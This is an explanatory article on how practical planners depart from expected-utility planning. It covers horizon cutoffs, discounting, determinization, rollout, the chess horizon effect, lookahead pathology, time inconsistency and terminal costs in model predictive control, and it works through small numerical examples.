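# Horizon truncation, discounting and determinization as departures from expected-utility planning

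## Expected-utility planning and where planners simplify it

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by working out what they will lead to. Operations research, control engineering and economics study much the same problem under other names. When actions have uncertain results, the textbook account of good planning comes from decision theory. The planner gives every possible course of events a number for how good it is. For each plan, it multiplies each number by the probability of that course of events under the plan, then adds the results to get the plan's expected utility. It picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

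Hardly any working planner carries out expected-utility planning in full. A program that steers a truck may ignore everything after some number of steps, give later rewards less weight, treat the outcomes of chance events as certain, or assume that a simple rule will drive the truck after the next move. Each shortcut replaces the quantity the designer wanted to maximize with a different one, so a planner can maximize the replacement perfectly and still behave badly.

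### A small Markov decision process

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards (numbers that measure how good a state or action is) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because a modeller can always include the relevant history in the state, though this increases the number of states.

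The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011; first published in 1999) uses an office robot as its example. In the simplest version, the state consists of four yes-or-no facts: whether there is undelivered mail, whether the user is waiting for coffee, whether the robot holds the mail, and whether it holds coffee. The robot can fetch mail, fetch coffee, deliver mail or deliver coffee. The first three actions always succeed. Delivering coffee succeeds with probability 0.3; otherwise nothing changes and the robot can try again. At every step the robot earns 3 if the user is not waiting for coffee and 1 if there is no undelivered mail.

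A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state (and, where there is a deadline, for every number of steps left). The return is the total reward along one course of events. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from there, and the optimal value is the highest that any policy attains. Richard Bellman's equation ties the optimal value with *t* steps left to the optimal value with one step fewer:

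$$V_t(s) = R(s) + \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t-1}(s')$$

Here *R(s)* is the reward in state *s*, *P* is the transition probability, and *V*₀ is *R*. A planner can start at the deadline and work backwards.

Suppose the robot is empty-handed, with mail undelivered and the user waiting for coffee. With two steps left, fetching and delivering the mail earns 1 for certain. Fetching coffee leaves time for one delivery attempt, with an expected reward of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the robot should fetch the mail. With three steps left, the mail plan earns 2, because the robot collects the reward for delivered mail twice. The coffee plan allows two delivery attempts, earning 6 if the first succeeds and 3 if only the second does, for an expected reward of 0.3 × 6 + 0.21 × 3 = 2.43. The robot should therefore fetch coffee first, and the same is true for any longer deadline.

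Many tasks have no deadline, so their total reward may be infinite. The common remedy is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The Bellman equation keeps its form, with γ in front of the sum and the same *V* on both sides, and at least one optimal policy does not depend on the time step.

### Why nobody runs the literal planner

A literal expected-utility planner finds the policy with the highest expected return in the true model. In the notation of Boutilier and colleagues, it maximizes

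$$EV(\pi) = \sum_h V(h)\,\Pr(h \mid \pi),$$

where π is a policy, *h* runs over all the histories that could unfold, and *V(h)* is the return along one of them. Doing this by brute force is hopeless even for the toy robot, which has 16 states and 4 actions and therefore 4¹⁶, about 4.3 billion, policies that ignore the clock.

The Bellman equation avoids that enumeration. One backward step takes, at worst, a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. So if someone can list the states, the problem is tractable, meaning that the time needed grows only polynomially with the length of the list. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that these problems are also "P-complete", which means that splitting the work over many processors most likely won't make them very fast to solve. They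 found that the versions without chance can be solved very fast in parallel, an early hint that ignoring chance could make planning faster.

But the list of states is usually enormous, because each extra yes-or-no fact doubles it. The full version of the office robot, with five rooms, five degrees of tidiness in the lab and the same four facts, has 400 states; twenty more facts would make it about 419 million. Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, measured difficulty against the length of the compact description instead of the length of the list. Deciding whether a plan with a sufficient chance of success exists is then EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the description. Restricting plans to a polynomial number of steps brings the problem down to PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists generally believe, but have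 not proved, that PSPACE-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time.

Hidden state makes planning harder. Suppose the robot can check for mail only in the mailroom, with a sensor that misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail when there is none 5% of the time. It must then plan over the infinitely many possible probability distributions over states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete even when every state is listed explicitly. They also showed that there is most likely no efficient way to act optimally, even if the machine can follow an answer stored after unlimited precomputation.

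Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm, however long it runs, can decide whether a good enough policy exists for every problem with hidden state and no deadline, with or without discounting. They extended the result to approximate answers only for undiscounted objectives, because if rewards are bounded, discounting makes everything beyond some distant step negligible, so a planner can stop there and bound its error.

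These are all worst-case results, so they describe how badly an algorithm can do on the hardest problem. Real problems often have structure that makes them easier. The theorems explain why people simplify, but they don't show which simplification to choose.

### Four simplifications and one template

The designer's objective is what the designer wants maximized in the real environment, such as total reward or the probability of reaching a goal. The surrogate objective is what the simplified planner maximizes when it picks an action.

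Planners depart from the designer's objective in four main ways. First, they limit how far ahead they look. A planner with a ten-step horizon either ignores everything after the tenth step or replaces it with a fixed estimate, called a tail value. Second, they may weight later reward differently, since a discount factor that makes the computation converge quickly need not match how much the designer cares about the future. Third, they simplify chance. FF-Replan, for example, plans as if each action had only one possible outcome and replans when something else happens. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, treat it as one extreme in a family of simplified models. Fourth, they make simplifying assumptions about their own later actions. In a rollout, the planner tries each possible next action and assumes that a given heuristic, called the base policy,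 makes every decision after that. *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) describes rollout as a one-step improvement on that heuristic.

Real systems mix these simplifications. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) includes a baseline planner for highway driving that uses all four. It optimizes over a short horizon, then estimates what comes next by simulating a standard car-following rule for some further steps, with the surrounding vehicles keeping to their lanes. A discount factor reduces later costs throughout.

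One formula covers all of this. In state *s*, the planner takes the action *a* with the highest surrogate value

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = R(s) + \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde V(s'),$$

where the tildes mark whatever the planner uses in place of the truth. Put the designer's discount factor, the true probabilities and the optimal value under the tildes, and the literal planner comes back. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the name "approximation in value space" for the case in which only the value function is a stand-in. That may look too narrow for a planner that searches many steps deep, but the paper points out that deep search fits the one-step form: the stand-in is then itself the solution of a planning problem with one step fewer.

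| What the planner simplifies | What changes in the formula |
|---|---|
| How far ahead it looks | Ṽ is the best return over the remaining steps of the horizon, plus a tail value (often zero) |
| The weight of later reward | γ̃ differs from the designer's discount factor, in the formula and inside Ṽ |
| Chance | P̃ puts all the probability on one next state, and Ṽ comes from the same chance-free model |
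| Its own later actions | Ṽ is the value of the base policy instead of the optimal value |

### Planning loss

Planning loss measures the cost of a simplification. It is the value that the planner's policy gives up against the best policy, when the designer's objective scores both in the true model. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, take the largest such difference over all states:

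$$\max_s \left[ V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\tilde\pi}(s) \right]$$

Here π* is the best policy and π̃ is the planner's policy. Both values use the discount factor from the designer's objective, even if the planning algorithm used a different one.

Suppose the designer of the office robot cares about three steps, but the planner looks at most two ahead. Starting empty-handed, the robot fetches the mail and gets 2 when 2.43 was available, a loss of 0.43. In every other state its first action is optimal, and after that its lookahead covers the remaining steps, so the planning loss over all states is 0.43. The planner forecast only 1 for the mail plan, half of what the robot gets, but that error is not part of the planning loss.

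### The ranking test

A planner uses its surrogate values only to rank actions. If a best action still ranks first, the planner behaves exactly as the literal planner would, even if every surrogate value is wrong.

The robot example also shows this. When the robot already holds both the mail and the coffee, the two-step planner computes 2.9 for delivering the mail first and 2.8 for delivering the coffee first. The three-step values are 5.43 and 5.33, so both estimates are too low by 2.53 and the planner still makes the right choice. When the robot is empty-handed, the estimates are off by less, 1.0 for the mail and 1.53 for the coffee, but the planner makes the wrong choice because the horizon cuts off more of the coffee plan than of the mail plan. Much of the value of fetching coffee comes from the second attempt at delivering it.

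Whether errors in a planner's value estimates change its choice depends on the difference between the error on one action and the error on another, relative to the true gap between the actions, rather than on the size of the errors alone. The planner picks an inferior action *b* over the best action *a\** when it overrates *b*, relative to *a\**, by more than the true gap between them. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) formalizes this by stating that if the error in comparing any pair of actions stays below the smallest gap between a best action and an inferior one, every action that the estimate ranks first is optimal. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In many problems, only a small share of states have narrow gaps. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) concludes that in such problems an estimate can be quite inaccurate over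 much of the state space and still yield the same policy.

When the ranking of actions changes, the planner's loss from a given starting state is the expected sum of the gaps of the actions it takes along the path it actually follows, discounted if the objective is. A single wrong choice loses little if its gap is narrow. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, give an example in which an agent can eat cake for an immediate reward, at a 50% risk of landing in a permanently bad state, or abstain. They set the numbers so that eating once is worse than abstaining by a tiny amount ε. An estimation error of ε is then enough to produce the worst policy, which is to eat at every opportunity. By their formula, this policy loses less than 2ε, because the chances to eat soon run out.

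Narrow gaps do real damage when mistakes can continue for a long time. In the same paper, a simulated bicycle must stay upright and reach a goal a kilometre away. A typical successful run takes 50,000 or more steps of a hundredth of a second, each of which matters little. With a coarse approximation of the state, policies from the ordinary Bellman equation at first circled the goal forever. Bellemare and colleagues then changed the equation to value inferior actions below their true value, which widens the gaps. This deliberately made the values less accurate, but the resulting policies reached the goal much sooner.

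*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) argues that errors resembling random noise do the most harm when they are about as large as the difference in value between the right action and a wrong one. If the difference is much larger than the noise, the planner still picks the right action, and if it is much smaller, picking the wrong one loses little value. The exception is when errors pass from state to state. A much worse action can then look best because it leads into a region where the estimates are all too high. This exception matters for simplified planners because their errors tend to follow this pattern. A planner that ignores the chance of failure overrates every route on which failure is likely, and it does so at each step, so the errors add up on the risky plan instead of cancelling out.

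## Looking ahead a fixed number of steps

### The H-step objective

A planner with a horizon of *H* steps chooses its next action by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H)\right],$$

where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward *t* steps from now, *s<sub>H</sub>* is the state in which the lookahead ends, and *V̂* is the tail value. Setting γ to 1 removes the discounting. A tail value of zero amounts to assuming that the world ends after *H* steps. Since only the ranking of actions matters, this does no harm if the omitted part is the same for every action. Trouble starts when some actions pay off later than others.

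Suppose an agent can work, which yields a reward of 1 per step, or build a machine, which yields nothing for 5 steps and then 3 per step forever. There is no discounting and the tail value is zero. Over *H* steps, working yields *H* and building yields 3(*H* − 5), so building is better only if *H* exceeds 7.5. A planner with a horizon of 7 therefore chooses to work, for a total of 7 rather than 6, while a planner with a horizon of 8 chooses to build, for a total of 9 rather than 8.

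A planner with a horizon of 7 or less therefore never builds. Replanning after every step doesn't help, because the planner faces the same comparison each time. After 100 steps it has earned 100, whereas building at the start would have earned 285, and the gap grows by 2 with each further step.

The horizon needed can be much longer than the time it takes to build. If building takes *n* steps and then yields *r* per step, the planner builds only if *H* exceeds *rn*/(*r* − 1). Planners with short horizons are therefore most likely to miss small permanent improvements. For a machine that takes 5 steps to build and then yields 1.1 per step instead of 3, *H* must be at least 56.

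### How much a cutoff can cost

Discounting makes it possible to bound the loss. Suppose that every reward lies between −*R*<sub>max</sub> and *R*<sub>max</sub> and that the tail value is zero. The rewards after step *H* then add up to at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma^H R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

in either direction, so the planner's estimate for each action is within ε of the truth. Opposite errors on two actions can make the planner pick one that is worse than the best by up to 2ε.

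The planner may make such a mistake at every step. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, handle this by imagining an agent that follows the planner for some number of steps and acts optimally afterwards. Each extra step under the planner's control adds a loss of at most 2ε, discounted for the delay. Adding these up gives the standard bound:

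$$\text{planning loss} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} = \frac{2\gamma^H R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This bound requires very long horizons. With γ = 0.99, the maximum possible return is 100 *R*<sub>max</sub>. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% of that, γ<sup>*H*</sup> must be no more than 0.00005, which takes 986 steps. Only 459 steps are needed to keep the error in the estimates within 1% of the maximum return. The rest are needed because the planner may repeat a small mistake forever. If no reward is negative, the cutoff can only make actions look worse than they are, so the factor of 2 drops out, but the guarantee still takes 917 steps.

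The build-or-work problem shows how pessimistic this bound is. With γ = 0.99, a horizon of 8 steps is still enough for the planner to build at once, which is optimal, so its planning loss is zero. The bound on the loss for that horizon is about 55,000, although no policy could earn more than 300.

The bound is so loose because it depends only on the size of the rewards and the discount factor. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) identified features of an accurately known MDP that make a short horizon safe. Some depend only on the rewards, some only on the transitions, and some on how the two interact. They derived loss bounds from these features and proved some of the bounds tight. Experiments on randomly generated MDPs agreed with the general pattern. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) also criticizes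 bounds that ignore structure and extends the structural approach to planners that have limited data and cannot observe the full state.

How much a planner loses by using a short horizon depends on the structure of the problem. If all rewards are nearly equal, no policy gains much over any other, so even a one-step planner loses little. If actions affect the immediate reward but not the next state, looking one step ahead is optimal however much the rewards vary. More often, an action influences later states, but the influence fades. Today's thermostat setting makes little difference to tomorrow's room temperature, so a heating planner needs a horizon about as long as the setting's effect lasts. The machine in the build-or-work problem is hard for short-horizon planners because its effect never fades and the steps needed to build it bring no reward.

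### The price of looking further

Whether a longer horizon is practical depends mostly on whether the planner can list the states. If it can, each extra step requires one more backward pass through the Bellman equation, so doubling the horizon doubles the work. If there are too many states to list, the planner can grow a tree of possible futures from the current state, but the computation then grows much faster with the horizon.

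Sparse sampling, an algorithm by Kearns and colleagues, needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. For each of the *k* available actions, it draws *C* next states. It repeats this from each sampled state down to depth *H*, where it assigns a value of zero. Then it works back to the root, averaging over the samples for each action and taking the best action at each state. The running time grows as (*kC*)<sup>*H*</sup>, which is exponential in the horizon but does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite. With two actions and three samples of each, the tree has 7,776 leaves at depth 5, about 60 million at depth 10 and about 3.7 quadrillion at depth 20. The paper's guarantee requires far more than three samples per action.

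In general, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth if it can learn about the problem only by calling the simulator. The paper's proof uses a problem whose states form a binary tree of depth *H*, with one action for each branch and a single reward at a randomly chosen leaf. Finding the reward requires on the order of 2<sup>*H*</sup> calls.

Many practical problems are easier. Discounting reduces the effect of errors deep in the tree on the root, so the planner can draw fewer samples there. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root with little extra error. The planner can also merge copies of the same state at the same depth, so if it can reach only 1,000 different states, no level of the tree needs more than 1,000 nodes.

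### Losses pushed past the cutoff

Chess programs face the same exponential growth, and in the early 1970s the best of them searched about five plies deep (a ply is one move by one player). At the cutoff, they scored the position with an evaluation function, a formula based on features such as the pieces each side has left, and used the score as the tail value. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, described a weakness this method causes and named it the horizon effect.

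His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), works through an example in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. The program searches three plies and then checks for captures. If the bishop retreats at once, Black advances a pawn and the program finds that the bishop is lost. But White can first push a pawn that attacks a black knight. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats, which uses up the three plies and leaves Black's trapping move just beyond the cutoff. The final check also misses that move because it isn't a capture, so the evaluation function counts the bishop as safe.

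White has given up a pawn and will still lose the bishop. On the next move the threat is again within the program's search depth, so the program looks for another way to delay it and may give up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

The same arithmetic applies outside chess. Suppose a loss of 3 is unavoidable, but the planner can accept a loss of 1 to push it past the cutoff. It compares a loss of 1 with a loss of 3 and delays. One move later it faces the same comparison and delays again. If it can do this five times, it loses 8 in all instead of 3, even though each decision is optimal under the H-step objective.

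Searching deeper doesn't remove the problem, because a delay can also push the loss past a later cutoff. One remedy at the time was to extend the most promising line by two plies, but Berliner points out that this catches a threat that takes one move to carry out and misses one that takes two. He instead examined the end of each line as carefully as the rest, so that the search stopped only in settled positions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, programs reduce the problem with quiescence search, which continues through unsettled positions such as those in the middle of an exchange, and by searching deeper after certain moves, especially checks.

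The cutoff can also make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's examples, White has a pawn close to promotion. Within three plies, the program can advance it and force Black to give up a knight to stop it. White could do better by first bringing its bishop around, after which the pawn would promote without Black being able to trade the knight for it. That takes longer than three plies, so the program advances the pawn immediately and gets only the knight. Berliner compares such a pawn to money in the bank, which a player should not spend before considering the different ways to spend it.

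### Stocks run down before the plan ends

With a tail value of zero, the planner also treats physical stocks, such as water in a reservoir, goods in a warehouse or charge in a battery, as worthless once the plan ends, so it uses them up beforehand.

Suppose a reservoir holds 10 units of water. Each unit earns 1 if the operator releases it in autumn and 3 in winter, when electricity is more expensive. An operator who plans only to the end of autumn releases all 10 units and earns 10, while waiting for winter would have earned 30. The same operator would empty the reservoir at any autumn price above zero.

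Upkeep and investment stop near the end of a finite plan for the same reason. In the build-or-work problem, a 100-step plan starts by building a machine. But if the machine broke down for good with 7 steps to go, the planner would not build another, because the new one could not make up for the time spent building it before the plan ended.

This is correct behaviour when the deadline is real, as for a shop that closes for good in March and should have empty shelves by then. It is a mistake if the shop stays open after the plan ends. The planner can avoid this mistake by requiring the final stock to be at least as large as the initial stock, or by assigning a value to whatever is left. That value need not be accurate. In the reservoir example, any value above 1 for each remaining unit makes the planner wait for winter, even though the true value is 3.

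Replanning before the plan ends sometimes prevents the depletion, because the planner may discard the steps that would cause it. This works only if those steps come late in the plan. If the horizon is short, the planner may start emptying the reservoir with its first action.

### When deeper search gives worse decisions

The loss bound shrinks as the horizon grows, but the actual loss can increase. Suppose one option pays 1 and ends, while another pays 0, then 2, then −10. A one-step planner compares 1 and 0 and correctly takes the first option. A two-step planner compares totals of 1 and 2 and takes the second, so it does worse than the one-step planner. A three-step planner compares totals of 1 and −8 and takes the first option again.

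Searching a little deeper does not always remove a dip like this. Around 1980, researchers found games in which decisions keep getting worse as the search gets deeper, almost until it reaches the end of the game, an effect called lookahead pathology. The searches used minimax, which gives each position the best value that the player to move can secure, assuming that the opponent does the same.

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, demonstrated the effect in a game devised by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid in which each square holds a 1 with probability 0.382 and otherwise a 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and discarding one half. When one square is left, the player who moved last wins if it holds a 1. The evaluation function counts the 1s on the remaining board, which is sensible because more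 1s make the player who moves last more likely to win.

Nau calculated how often minimax picks the right move when one move wins and the other loses. With 15 moves left, searching one move deep is right 58.8% of the time. At 5 moves deep the figure is 56.3%, and at 13 moves it is 50.1%, barely better than chance. At 14 moves, the search can determine the outcome and is always right. The decline up to 13 moves occurs even though the evaluation function gets much better further down the tree. With three moves left, a one-move search is right 94.7% of the time.

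To find the cause, Nau changed only how the board is filled. Each branch of the game tree gets a random +1 or −1, and a final square holds a 1 if the branches leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history then tend to have similar values, whereas neighbouring positions in Pearl's game are independent. Deeper search generally helped in simulations of 3,200 of these games for each length. With 14 moves left, accuracy rose from 87.7% at a depth of one to 98.1% at a depth of 12. Chess and checkers are more like this game than Pearl's, since a strong position usually leads to other strong positions.

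Early endings, like similarity between neighbouring positions, help protect real games from pathology, in which searching deeper leads to worse decisions. Pearl showed that, in a certain class of games, the evaluation error must fall by more than half with each extra level of search to avoid pathology. The pathology disappears if some lines of play end early at random, as they do in chess when a player blunders into checkmate.

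Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, showed that a more realistic model of evaluation errors is enough to make deeper search helpful, even if neighbouring positions don't have similar values. Earlier models treated every position as a win or a loss and gave the evaluation function a fixed chance of confusing the two. Luštrek used a continuous scale with the same amount of random noise at every depth. When neither side is clearly ahead at the root, the same is true a few moves away, but positions further down can be clearly won or lost, and noise seldom reverses a clear result. Pathology returns if the evaluation function can give only a few different scores, and it is more likely if each position offers many moves.

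Some real games also show pathology. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found pathological situations in two chess endgames, a modified form of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. Luštrek also reports frequent but mild pathology in finding paths on maps from commercial computer games. This was partly because the algorithm moved *d* steps after each *d*-step search, so it searched more often when *d* was small. The algorithm also learned more effectively at small depths.

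Unlike minimax, the newer method of Monte Carlo tree search, made famous by the Go program AlphaGo, builds its tree through many simulated lines of play and scores a move by the average result of the lines that pass through it. The most common version, UCT, favours moves with good averages but adds a bonus for moves it has tried less often. The exploration constant sets the size of this bonus. UCT finds the best move if it runs for long enough, but its choice of move may get worse along the way.

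Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested this on artificial two-player games in which every position is a win for one side. When a player has a winning position, one designated move always keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings, with a maximum depth of 50 moves, and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 iterations. They varied the number of moves per position and the exploration constant, and drew evaluation scores from the distribution of scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives to won and lost positions.

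At a critical rate of 1, more search made UCT's decisions worse under every combination of settings. At 0.9, this happened mostly when there were many moves per position and a large exploration constant. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. Ordinary minimax search was also prone to it in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that, at a critical rate of 1, a large enough exploration constant causes pathology even if the evaluation function is perfect. UCT then explores all branches about equally, so its averages include lines that no competent player would choose. In a game with two moves per position, all positions one level below the winning move are wins, compared with half of those one level below the losing move. The difference between these shares halves at each further level, so the averages for the two moves become harder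 to tell apart. The theorem requires an extreme exploration constant, about 330 for a search of 100 iterations, but in the experiments pathology often appeared at much lower values.

Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches as a stand-in for the true result and estimated that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled were unforgiving, with critical rates above 0.9. But chess also has many forgiving positions, whereas their artificial games keep the same critical rate throughout. They did not test whether UCT gets worse with more search in chess. They advise anyone who uses the method to plot its performance against the amount of search before deploying it.

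## Replanning with a horizon that moves forward

A planner with a limited horizon usually plans *H* steps ahead, takes only the first action, observes the resulting state, and plans *H* steps ahead again from there. The horizon moves forward by one step each time. Control engineers call this receding-horizon control or model predictive control (MPC). It handles disturbances well because each new plan starts from the system's actual state.

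Each plan maximizes the *H*-step objective from its own starting point, but the planner carries out only the first action of each plan and discards the rest. The resulting behaviour may not match any single plan, and it need not be optimal for any horizon.

### A prize that is never taken

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an example in which an agent can take a prize once. The prize is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent doesn't discount, and its window covers only the current step and the next one. At the first step it compares 1/2 with 2/3, so it plans to wait once and then take the prize. At the second step the window has moved and the choice is between 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never gets the prize.

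A longer horizon doesn't help. With a horizon of 1,000, every plan takes the prize at its thousandth step, but the planner always replans before reaching that step, so it waits forever. Waiting forever is suboptimal for every finite horizon. If only the first *N* steps count, the best policy takes the prize at step *N* and earns *N*/(*N* + 1), while waiting forever earns 0.

Without a deadline or discounting, this problem has no optimal policy, since waiting one more step always makes a larger prize available. A deadline of 100 steps makes the comparison fairer, because the best policy then earns 100/101. If the prize disappears after step 100 and the planner's model includes this, the two-step planner also earns 100/101, because at step 100 its model predicts no reward from waiting. If the designer stops counting rewards after step 100 and the model leaves this out, the planner keeps waiting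 and earns 0.

Lattimore and Hutter think serious cases are rare in game-playing programs, since most strategic games don't have rewards like these. The chess programs Berliner described came close, though, because the horizon effect is the same loop with a loss instead of a prize.

### Why the plans change

Economists call this behaviour time inconsistency, when an agent makes a plan and later changes it despite learning nothing new. Many people also do this, preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

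In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that if the weight of a reward depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that keeps plans stable. To see why, let *w<sub>j</sub>* be the weight of a reward *j* steps away. Today the agent compares a reward one step away with another two steps away, and the ratio of their weights is *w*<sub>2</sub>/*w*<sub>1</sub>. Tomorrow the ratio for the same two rewards will be *w*<sub>1</sub>/*w*<sub>0</sub>. If these ratios differ, the agent will change its mind about some pair of rewards. Stable plans therefore require the same ratio at every delay, and weights with a constant ratio are exponential.

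A moving window breaks this rule at its edge. Without discounting, the ratio is 1 inside the window and 0 at the cutoff. With a discount factor γ, the ratio is γ inside the window but still 0 at the cutoff, so a planner that discounts exponentially over a limited window can also be inconsistent.

Lattimore and Hutter extended Strotz's result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent's plans are stable in every environment if and only if its weights at each age are proportional to its original weights for the same dates. A fixed lifetime meets this condition, because a reward at step 80 of 100 counts fully whether the agent considers it at step 1 or step 79. But the designer must know the lifetime in advance, and the agent will run down its stocks towards the end. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in a discount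 factor, cause only small losses.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. The two-step agent in the prize example expects to take the prize at the next step, and it is wrong every time. An agent that knows this about itself can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Suppose it takes the prize at odd-numbered steps and waits at even-numbered ones. At an odd step, it knows that it would wait next, so taking the prize now beats getting nothing within the window. At an even step, it knows that it will take a bigger prize next, so it waits. No self has a reason to deviate, and the agent collects 1/2 at the first step, which is far from the best result but better than 0.

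A stable plan can still be a poor one. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that, even with consistent discounting, every effective horizon is too short for some task.

### What to put at the end of the window

In engineering, an MPC controller typically has to bring a system to a target state and keep it there. Each step has a stage cost, which penalizes distance from the target and control effort. The designer wants a low total cost over an unlimited future, but the controller minimizes the sum of stage costs only over a finite window.

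If the planner adds the exact tail value, which is the optimal value of the state in which the window ends, its *H*-step problem is the original problem with everything after step *H* already solved. The first action of the best plan is then optimal in the original problem, and so is the first action after each replanning. This holds for any horizon, even a single step. In the prize example with 100 steps, the exact tail value of an untaken prize is 100/101 at every step up to the last, so a two-step planner waits until step 100 and then takes the prize.

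Computing the exact tail value is usually as hard as solving the original problem, so engineers use substitutes. Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2018) trace the history of these substitutes in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control*. Early methods used a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end at or near the target. Later methods used a terminal cost, which penalizes the state at the end of the window.

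A terminal constraint works because it always leaves the controller a good fallback. Suppose the current plan ends at the target, where staying costs nothing. After the first action, the controller can keep the rest of the plan and add one step of staying at the target. The best new plan therefore costs no more than the old plan minus the cost of the first action. The planned cost falls at every step until the system arrives, and the controller cannot postpone arrival forever, unlike the agent that keeps postponing the prize. A terminal cost can have the same effect if, from every state, some action lowers it by at least the stage cost. A terminal cost with this property is called a control Lyapunov function, and it is usually hard to find one for a whole state space.

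The drawback of terminal constraints is that the window must be long enough to reach the target. Lorenzen, Alamo and colleagues (2025), in *MPC-based motion planning for non-holonomic systems in non-convex domains*, note that engineers often omit the constraint for this reason, and robots then easily get stuck. In their simulation, a wheeled robot is 2.5 units from its target, with a box in between. The robot plans ten steps of 0.2 seconds each and has a top speed of 0.31, so it can cover at most 0.62 units within the window. A standard tracking controller, used outside the conditions its convergence proof requires, drives the robot up to the box and leaves it there. From the middle of the near side, the robot would have to travel about 1.4 units around the box before getting any closer to the target.

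Lorenzen and colleagues keep the ten-step window but change what happens at its end. A separate program first finds a rough path around the obstacles. Every plan must end with the robot at rest somewhere on this path, and is penalized for the part of the path that remains. They prove that the robot always arrives if the path is clear of obstacles, a first plan exists, and the robot can correct small deviations from the path with a small enough penalty. The robot need not follow the path exactly, and in simulations it took shorter routes when the window was longer.

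### The turnpike property

Many controllers do well without any terminal cost or constraint. The usual explanation is the turnpike property, named after the way a driver on a long trip joins a motorway early and leaves it late. In many problems, the best plan for a long period likewise goes quickly to the best steady state, stays near it, and departs only towards the end. Breiten and Pfeiffer (2018), in *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method*, state it for a plan of length *T* as

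$$\|y(t) - y^\diamond\| \le M\left(e^{-\lambda t} + e^{-\lambda (T-t)}\right),$$

where *y*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, *y*<sup>⋄</sup> is the best steady state, and *M* and λ are positive constants that do not depend on *T*. The first term covers the approach and the second the departure.

The departure is the part of a finite plan that neglects the future, for example by emptying a reservoir. If its window is long enough, a moving-horizon controller replans before reaching that part, so it keeps carrying out the approach. But the departure still slightly affects the first action, so without terminal conditions the usual guarantee is only that the system settles near the best steady state, at a distance that shrinks as the window grows. Breiten and Pfeiffer studied linear problems with quadratic costs. They added a simple linear terminal cost derived from the steady state and proved that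 the distance between the controller's behaviour and the optimal behaviour shrinks exponentially with the length of the window.

These guarantees have conditions. Grüne and Zanon (2024), in *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, give an example with a state *x* that doubles at every step unless the controller intervenes:

$$x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k, \qquad \text{stage cost} = u_k^2.$$

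Doing nothing has zero stage cost, so it is the best plan for every window, and the state grows without limit. Doing nothing is also optimal over an infinite future, so the short window does not cause this growth. The cause is that the stage cost omits the designer's goal of returning the state to zero.

Grüne and Zanon showed that a suitable terminal cost can make up for what a finite window leaves out. Suppose the controller adds a small penalty of 0.1*x*² at the end of the window. Under the best action, the state still grows by a factor of 1.82 per step with a one-step window and 1.47 with a two-step window. With three steps the factor is 0.97, so the state slowly returns to zero, and with five it is 0.54. The weight of 0.1 does not estimate any quantity well, but a longer window gives the state more time to grow, so even a small penalty at the end justifies acting early when the window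 is long enough.

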